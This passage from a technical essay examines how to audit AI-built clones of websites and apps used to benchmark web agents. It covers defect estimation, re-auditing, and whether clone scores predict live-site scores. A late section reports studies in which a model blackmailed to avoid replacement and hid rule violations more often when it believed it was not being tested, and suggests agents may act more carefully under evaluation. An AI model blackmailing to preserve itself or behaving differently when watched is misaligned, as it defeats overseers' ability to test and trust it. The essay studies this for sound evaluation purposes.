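This gives 19.4, with a standard error of about 3, so the number of undiscovered defects could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about nine.

The formula rests on several assumptions, each of which an audit can easily break:

- The clone stays the same during both reviews, so nobody repairs anything in between.
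- The reviewers work independently. If they talk to each other or follow the same checklist, they will tend to find the same defects, and the estimate will be too low. If one tests bookings and the other tests messages, they will have few defects in common, and it will be too high.
- Someone matches the two lists correctly. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where an error in a genetic test makes one animal look like two and inflates the estimate. In the example above, if nobody noticed that two of the six shared defects were the same fault in different words, the estimate would jump from 20 to 30.
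- All defects are equally easy to find.

The last assumption causes the most trouble. Suppose a clone has ten obvious defects, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer would find 11 defects, and 8.5 of these would be found by both. The formula would estimate a total of about 14, implying that fewer than one remained undetected, when six or seven would. The estimate is too low because the defects both reviewers find are mostly the obvious ones.

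Software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a document after an inspection, and their results are a reason for caution. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so its estimates are too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* finds that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method is accurate enough and the underestimation is substantial. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) also gives four as the minimum.

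With four or more reviewers, developers can use a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Briand, El Emam and colleagues recommend such a model with a "jackknife" estimator. In its simplest form, the estimator takes the number of defects found and adds (t − 1)/t times the number that only one reviewer found, where t is the number of reviewers. If four reviewers found 16 defects, and six of those were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate would be 16 + ¾ × 6 = 20.5. The survey *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations favoured a model of this kind, but that there was too little experience of using it in practice.

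The separate catches can also be batches of bug reports. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses the method to predict the total number of bugs while a large group of paid or volunteer testers is still working. In its worked example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch, and the predicted total is 24. A team auditing a clone could apply the same calculation to successive agent trials. But agents that have never seen the original will all tend to miss the same differences from it, so the estimate would mainly cover faults that are visible in the clone alone.

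When the two-reviewer estimate is wrong, it is usually too low, so it is better evidence for continuing than for stopping. If it suggests that ten defects remain, the team should plan another round, but an estimate of zero is much weaker evidence that none remain. Four independent reviews of one to two hours each would take four to eight hours, not far above what *WebHarbor* already spends on a site. A team could do this for a few clones chosen at random and use the results to estimate how much its ordinary reviews miss.

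None of the four projects mentions either method when describing its reviews. Liu and colleagues come closest with their random sample, which would support a limit of this kind if they published how many items they inspected and how many defects they found.

### When to audit again

An approval applies to one build of the clone, one set of tasks and one version of the original. The audit record should identify all three, because a change to any of them can make the approval out of date.

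| What has changed | What to repeat automatically | What a person should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | All the checks, with agent trials of the new tasks | The comparison for every flow that the new tasks use |
| The clone's code | All the checks, including the regression tests | The comparison for flows that use the changed part |
| The seed data | The reset test, the stored answers and the verifier trials | Tasks whose answers or near misses have changed |
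| The original | Nothing, because the clone is the same as before | The recorded steps in the original |

A reviewer audits a *WebHarbor* site again when it gets new tasks, because the tasks may need pages the clone lacks or reveal shortcuts in the existing ones. The reviewer can skip any flow that the new tasks do not use.

Repairs can also lead to new tasks. In Pandya and colleagues' pipeline, a task enters the collection only if an agent can complete it through the interface. Once the developers repaired EchoStay's guest-count control, the pipeline could generate tasks that had been impossible before, which no earlier audit could have covered.

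Code changes too often for people to do a full audit after every change. *WebHarbor*'s sites received an average of 3.2 code submissions each. Automated checks can run on every submission, and a person can then review the flows that use the changed part. A new label on the cabin page needs only a quick look, but a change to search, sign-in or how the clone stores bookings affects most tasks and justifies a wider comparison. Pandya and colleagues regenerate and revalidate the database their verifiers rely on whenever seed data change, which guards against outdated stored answers.

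A redesign of the original software is the easiest change to miss, because every automated check on the clone will still pass. To catch it, someone has to repeat the steps in the audit record on the original and compare the results with the saved screenshots and recordings. This is much quicker than a new audit, since the reviewer only needs to open the clone if something has changed.

How often to check the original for changes depends on the site. *WebHarbor* found that 22% of WebVoyager tasks had become outdated within about three years of the benchmark's publication in 2024. Some of these tasks were outdated only because their dates had passed, so the figure doesn't measure how often sites are redesigned, but it suggests that checking a busy commercial site every few months is reasonable. If the developers update the clone to match a changed original, they should run all the agents again,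 because scores from the old and new versions come from different tests.

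## What scores in an audited clone say about the real software

Reviewers' approval of a clone does not show that an agent would score the same in the real software, because the reviewers compared the two applications and never measured an agent in the real one. If an agent completes 80% of the tasks in an approved clone of a lodging site, its success rate on the same tasks in the real site is still unknown. Anyone who publishes a score from a clone should therefore state what they intend it to show about the original.

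### Four claims about realism

A developer might make any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Matching flows: the listed flows behave alike in the clone and the original | A dated side-by-side record of each flow, including the steps that nobody compared |
| Same ranking: agents finish in the same order in both | Several agents, some of them close in ability, attempting the same tasks in both |
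| Equal scores: an agent succeeds equally often in both | The same tasks and the same grader, with enough runs to rule out a difference that matters |
| Predicting deployment: an agent treats real users' requests as it treats the clone's tasks | Records of the agent's work on real requests, including its mistakes and side effects |

A side-by-side audit provides evidence only that the clone's flows match those of the real software. Agents can still rank differently in the two, because a difference that reviewers consider minor, such as a dark colour theme, may hinder one agent and not another. Even a crude clone can preserve the ranking if the agents are far apart in ability, since a strong agent will beat a weak one almost anywhere. A fair test of whether a clone preserves the ranking therefore needs some agents of similar ability.

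To show that an agent scores about the same on the clone and the original, the developer should choose a tolerable difference in advance, such as five points, and run enough tasks to rule out a larger one. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test rarely detects one. If the agent's result differs between clone and original on a fifth of the tasks, in either direction, it takes about 310 tasks to bring the 95% margin of error down to five points. Even then, that is enough only if the measured difference is close to zero.

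Even if an agent scored the same in the clone and the real software, the score would not show how it behaves in deployment. Real users write vaguer requests than test designers do, change their minds, and give the agent access to their own money and messages. The score also counts only successes, so an agent that gives up on a booking gets the same mark as one that books the wrong week. Someone deploying the agent needs to know what happened in the failures.

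### WebHarbor's comparison with live sites

*WebHarbor* compares four agents' scores on the live WebVoyager benchmark with their scores in clones of the same sites. The agents are a small and a large version of the open model Qwen3-VL, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Orchard-4B, a small web agent named after *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents.

| Agent | Live score (%) | Clone score (%) | Rise in points | Live score as a share of clone score |
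|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | 4.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | 10.0 | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | 18.8 | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | 10.2 | 84% |

The four agents rank in the same order in both columns, which the team presents as strong consistency. Four agents can finish in 24 different orders, so a random order would match about 4% of the time. The match is therefore some evidence that the clones and the live sites measure related abilities. The team also reports that all six pairs of agents keep their order, but this follows from the matching ranking and isn't additional evidence.

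The order of the top three agents is uncertain because only 3.8 points separate them in the clones. The paper does not state how many tasks the clone scores cover, but even with all 643 WebVoyager tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two of these agents would be nearly five points if their results were independent. The correlation of 0.80 between the two sets of scores is also weak evidence that they are related, because there are only four agents. Unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in five.

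The scores themselves differ between the live sites and the clones. GPT-5.1 is 18.2 points behind Orchard-4B on the live sites but only 3.8 points behind in the clones. Its lead over the small Qwen model grows from 3.3 points on the live sites to 11.9 in the clones, so someone choosing between those two models would see a clear winner only in the clones.

*WebHarbor* attributes the higher clone scores to less interference from changed content and restricted access. Blocking can have an effect of this size. Pandya and colleagues ran two models on live WebVoyager tasks, with and without a hosted browser service that avoids most bot-blocking. With the service, one model's score rose from 50.9% to 66.5% and the other's from 55.6% to 71.5%, so access alone changed each score by about 16 points.

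However, at least some of the live scores in the *WebHarbor* comparison already had this protection. *WebHarbor* takes the small Qwen model's 52.6% from *OpenWebRL* (2026), a project that trains agents by trial and error on live websites. *OpenWebRL* also reports 66.4% for the large Qwen model, the same score that *WebHarbor* lists. Both scores come from a curated, 595-task version of WebVoyager, run with a browser service that solves CAPTCHAs. Some blocking probably remained, since *OpenWebRL* also reports a separate success rate that excludes blocked pages and lost connections. But both models scored ten points higher in the clones, so blocked and outdated tasks are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

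A simple calculation also counts against a single common cause. Suppose a share b of the live tasks is impossible for every agent and the clone is otherwise identical. Then

live score = (1 − b) × clone score,

and the last column of the table should show the same percentage for every agent. Instead it runs from 75% to 94%, which would put b anywhere between 6% and 25%. The two models that Pandya and colleagues tested fit this formula much better. Both kept about 77% of their score when the researchers removed the browser service.

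The agents in the *WebHarbor* table may have faced different amounts of blocking. GPT-5.1's 75% is close to that 77%, as we would expect if its live score was measured without a service of this kind. This is only a possibility, because the paper does not describe the browser used for that score. If so, correcting for the blocking would raise GPT-5.1's live score to about 73%, above the large Qwen model's 66.4%, and the live and clone rankings would no longer match.

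The clones may also be easier because they hold less content than the originals and their pages don't change between visits. The grading may differ too, because *WebHarbor* uses an AI judge for live WebVoyager tasks and verifiers for its own benchmark. The two sets of tasks may not be identical either. The table's caption mentions only that the sites are the same, although the coding agents had instructions to reuse suitable WebVoyager tasks word for word. Both explanations probably contribute to the rise, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

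### A test to separate the two explanations

To find out whether the clones are easier, researchers would need to remove blocked and outdated tasks from both sides of the comparison:

1. A person does each task on the live site and in the clone on the same day, and drops any task that is no longer possible on the live site.
2. Each agent attempts every remaining task several times in both places, with the same browser service, window size and step limit.
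3. The same grader judges all the runs, and people check a sample of its verdicts.
4. A reviewer who has not seen the clone results marks each live run in which the site blocked the agent.
5. The researchers remove the tasks with blocked runs from both sets of results and compare the scores on the rest.

Removing blocked tasks only from the live results would leave two different sets of tasks, and the blocked sites may be unusually hard or easy. If the scores agree after the last step, blocking and outdated tasks caused the rise. If the clone scores remain several points higher, the clones are easier, since the tasks, browser and grader are the same. *WebHarbor* reports that about 78% of WebVoyager tasks, or roughly 500, are still current, which is enough to detect a moderate difference.

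Open-source software would allow an even cleaner test. Researchers could install GitLab in a sandbox, have a coding agent write a clone of it, and run the same tasks in both. The sandboxed original would not block the agent being tested, and its content would not change, so any consistent difference in scores would have to come from the clone. The researchers could then fix one suspected cause in the clone at a time, such as a lack of similar projects in the search results, and see how much the gap shrinks.

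Neither version would settle the matter for bookings and payments on commercial sites, which researchers cannot repeat freely on the original.

### How the choice of tasks changes a ranking

Elsewhere in the same paper, the ranking of agents does differ between live sites and clones. *WebHarbor* compares four versions of the small Qwen model. The base model had no extra training, and a "starter" version was trained on 412 recorded runs. The other two both began from the starter version. OpenWebRL-4B was then trained on live websites, and WebHarbor-4B in the clones.

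| Model | Live WebVoyager | Live Online-Mind2Web | WebHarbor test set | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.6 | 32.0 | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| Starter | 60.2 | 47.0 | 29.1 | 26.1 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1 | 67.0 | 19.7 | 20.4 |
| WebHarbor-4B | 81.2 | 70.4 | 30.0 | 28.8 |

After practice on live sites, OpenWebRL-4B scored 13.9 points higher than the starter version on WebVoyager but 9.4 points lower on the 306 WebHarbor test tasks. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI judge also scored OpenWebRL-4B about ten points below the starter version.

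WebArena, which other researchers built independently, ranks these two models in the same order as the WebHarbor test set, so the reversal doesn't show that the clones are inaccurate. Tasks on the live benchmarks mostly involve finding public information, while many tasks in WebHarbor and WebArena require the agent to use an account and change stored data. Practice on public pages may have improved the first skill and weakened the second. A claim about ranking therefore has to specify the type of task, since agents may rank the same when looking up information but not on other tasks.

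The base model's score depended more on the choice of tasks than on whether the sites were live or cloned. It scored 52.6% on live WebVoyager and 62.8% in clones of the same sites, a difference of about ten points. On the WebHarbor test set, a different set of clone tasks, it scored 19.7%, about 43 points below its score in the WebVoyager clones.

The AI judge gave GPT-6-Astra a near-maximum score on the WebHarbor test set, and the team describes the set as saturated for the leading models. When several agents score near 100%, their order depends on a handful of tasks and on grading errors. The comparison with live WebVoyager included no agent that strong, so it provides no evidence about how today's leading models would rank.

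### ScaleWoB's check on real phone apps

Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of claim on phones by giving five agents 20 tasks in 17 real apps, including Reddit, Spotify and Booking, and having people judge the results. The agents ranked in the same order as they had on the 120 tasks in the simulated apps. Five agents can be ranked in 120 different orders, so a match by chance is unlikely.

A sample of 20 tasks is still very small. Each task is worth five percentage points, and an agent that completes half of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. The two best agents scored 42.5% and 38.75% in the simulated apps. If those were also their true rates on the real apps, the better agent would score higher in only about 53% of 20-task samples, tie in about 12% and lose in the rest. Even a perfect clone would often fail to reproduce the full order in a check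 this small, so the exact match is partly luck. It supports a general relation between scores in the two settings, but not the order of neighbouring agents, and certainly not equal scores.

The real tasks were similar to the simulated ones. About half asked for information, such as the cheapest flight from Beijing to Shanghai on each of the next three days. The others made small changes, such as liking a post or adding an item to a list of favourites. None involved buying something, making a booking or sending a message. The simulated tasks include a purchase with a new delivery address and a wallet top-up, and the check on real apps provides no direct evidence about either.

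The same five agents rank very differently on AndroidWorld, another phone benchmark. GUI-Owl-1.5 has the highest reported score there, 71.6%, but came last in the simulated apps with 9.2%. Part of that gap comes from scoring, because Liu and colleagues ran this agent only on the 74 tasks that need no structured answer and counted the other 46 as failures. But it also came last on those 74 tasks alone, with 14.9%. As with the small Qwen models, a ranking from one set of tasks does not necessarily hold for another.

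### Why training gains are different evidence

Several projects trained agents in clones and then tested them elsewhere. The table gives their scores before and after training. "Mind2Web" means the live Online-Mind2Web benchmark, and WebArena-Lite is a subset of WebArena tasks.

| Project and model | Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebHarbor*, Qwen3-VL-4B | Live WebVoyager | 60.2 | 81.2 |
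| | Mind2Web | 47.0 | 70.4 |
| Pandya and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | Live WebVoyager | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| | Mind2Web | 40.5 | 43.4 |
| VeriEnv, Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| | Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 13.2 | 20.5 |
| VeriEnv, Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| | Mind2Web, 220 tasks | 11.4 | 24.5 |

The VeriEnv figures come from *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, which excluded Mind2Web tasks on sites that blocked the agents. It also excluded the sites in its test benchmarks from training, so the models had not practised on copies of them.

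The *WebHarbor* gains are the largest, but differences in counting probably inflate them. The "before" scores come from *OpenWebRL*, whose main success rate includes tasks that ended in a blocked page, while the "after" scores exclude invalid runs. On Mind2Web, only 139 of the 300 tasks were valid for all three trained models. The gain on the 128 of these that were requests for information was 15.1 points, compared with 23.4 in the table. That is still a large improvement, and the three projects together are good evidence that practice in clones can help an agent elsewhere.

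This does not prove that the clones are accurate, because training and measurement require different things from a clone. Training requires that the clone exercise some skill that is useful elsewhere, such as opening a menu or noticing that a click did nothing, while measurement requires that scores in the clone correspond to scores in the original. If every search in a lodging clone were too easy, agents could still learn to fill in the booking form there, but their scores would be too high. Conversely, fifty perfectly faithful tasks might measure agents fairly well but be far too few to train on.

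Pandya and colleagues found that training raised their model's average score in the synthetic environments by 30.6 points, from 36.5% to 67.1%. Its scores on the live benchmarks rose less, by between 2.9 and 7.7 points, depending on the benchmark and browser. The researchers expected modest gains on the live benchmarks because most of their environments cover applications behind a login, while the live tasks mostly use public pages.

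They also varied the amount of training data while keeping the environments fixed. As the number of training runs rose from 6,400 to 20,000, the average score in the environments kept rising. The live WebVoyager score barely changed, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. A developer who looked only at the synthetic scores would have thought the model was still getting better at using the web. Unlike adding runs, adding environments helped, and the WebVoyager score was highest with the full set.

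Training can also succeed when the scoring is poor. Students judged only 76% of the VeriEnv verifiers they checked to be correct, yet both models improved. The training used only the runs that passed, and it could still work if some that had passed wrongly were mixed in with many useful examples. Errors matter more in a published score, because every wrong verdict is counted in it.

### What an audit cannot cover

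*WebHarbor* limits its claims to the tasks it proposed and the audits its reviewers carried out. It warns that a strong result "does not guarantee equivalent performance or safe behavior on live websites". Even a careful audit cannot cover several parts of the real setting.

Reviewers can vouch only for the flows they compared. Users often combine applications, for example by finding a flight confirmation in their email and then booking a cabin for the same dates. The simulated apps that Liu and colleagues built do not yet support tasks across several apps, so reviewers could approve the email and lodging clones separately without learning whether an agent can carry the dates correctly from one to the other.

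Content on a real site can change while an agent is using it. On a lodging site, for example, someone else may book a cabin while the agent is comparing reviews. Testers can add some of this difficulty to a clone. The Uber replica that Garg and colleagues built has settings that make the search for a driver slow or cause it to fail. This measures how an agent copes with problems the designers thought of, but live sites will produce others.

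One *WebHarbor* task asks the agent to message a cleaner on a clone of Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, and report the replies. Since the clone runs without the real service, a program has to provide those replies. A real cleaner might ask how many rooms there are, answer two days later or decline the job. Reviewers can check that messages arrive, but not how thousands of strangers would respond.

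A clone with a login form can test whether an agent enters a password correctly, but not how often the real company would present a CAPTCHA, lock the account or demand a code from the owner's phone. The 16-point difference that Pandya and colleagues measured suggests these access barriers can matter as much as the choice of model.

**Later versions.** An audit describes the original on the day of the visit, so a redesign the following week can make the record misleading.

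Other builders give similar warnings. Liu and colleagues ask users to treat their benchmark as a controlled research tool, not as evidence that an agent is ready to work unsupervised. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* recommends further study of how agents trained in clones behave in real use, and separate safety tests before anyone deploys them.

### Whether agents recognise a clone as a test

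An agent might also behave differently in a clone because it recognises the setting as a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell apart 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Gemini and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

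Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and two other studies from 2025 suggest that it can. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models in an invented company where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control what the model concluded. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues did vary the models' awareness of being tested, and found that raising it reduced hidden rule violations while lowering it increased them.

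These experiments used 2025 models and situations designed to tempt them, and none compared a clone with the original software. Recognizing a test probably affects whether an agent asks permission before spending money more than whether it can operate a date picker. If the effect also occurs in clones, agents will tend to look more careful in tests than they are in real use.

Details unrelated to page quality often reveal that a site is a clone. Many *WebHarbor* tasks require the agent to sign in with an address ending in "test.com" and the password "TestPass123!". A task on the Carvana clone contains the phrases "demo valuation" and "simulated offer", and another contains "this local Compass environment". The replicas that Garg and colleagues host have names such as "Omnizon" and web addresses that begin with "evals".

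A reviewer's judgement that a clone looks realistic does not address this problem, because the reviewer compares pages and flows with the original, and these details would not count as differences in either. The agent also reads the task and, in the *WebHarbor* experiments, receives the page's address at every step. A page could still come with an obvious test account even if no person could distinguish it from the original.

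Finding out whether the agent recognizes the clone as a test requires an experiment. Researchers could collect runs of the same harmless tasks from the clone and the live site, and ask the model which runs came from a test. They could then give the clone ordinary account names, a neutral address and naturally worded tasks, and see whether the agent's behavior changes. For a booking agent, they could measure how often it asks before paying and how often it admits a mistake. If nothing changes, these clues probably don't matter, although the agent may still be noticing others.

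### A model disclosure statement

Developers can help readers interpret a score by publishing a short statement beside it. The example below, for an invented lodging clone, assumes that two reviewers found 12 and 10 defects, with six in common.

- **Claim:** The flows listed below matched the real site on the dates given, apart from the open defects. We do not claim that agents rank the same or score equally on the real site, or that these results predict behaviour in deployment.
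- **Reference version:** We compared the clone's build of June 10, 2026 with the lodging site as it appeared on June 3 to a guest in the United States. We used US English, US dollars, New York time and a window of 1280 by 1000 pixels. We have kept screenshots and recordings of every step.
- **Flows compared:** Signing in, searching by date, saving a cabin, reading reviews, messaging a host, and booking as far as the payment button. We did not compare payment, confirmation, cancellation or refunds.
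- **Reviewers:** Two people who had not worked on the clone reviewed the same build separately, for three hours each. They found 16 different defects. The overlap between their lists suggests that up to nine more may remain, and this method tends to underestimate.
- **Defects left open:** We repaired 14 defects and retested the affected flows. The map is still static, so agents cannot drag or zoom it. Pages load at once, while the real site takes a few seconds, which may make the clone slightly easier.
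- **Live comparison:** Three agents attempted 40 information tasks in the clone and on the real site between June 12 and 14. All three scored higher in the clone, by 2.5 to 10 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points for each agent. We made no live comparison for bookings or messages.
- **Signs of a test:** The task instructions include test account names, and the agent can see the clone's local address. We have not measured whether this affects its behaviour.
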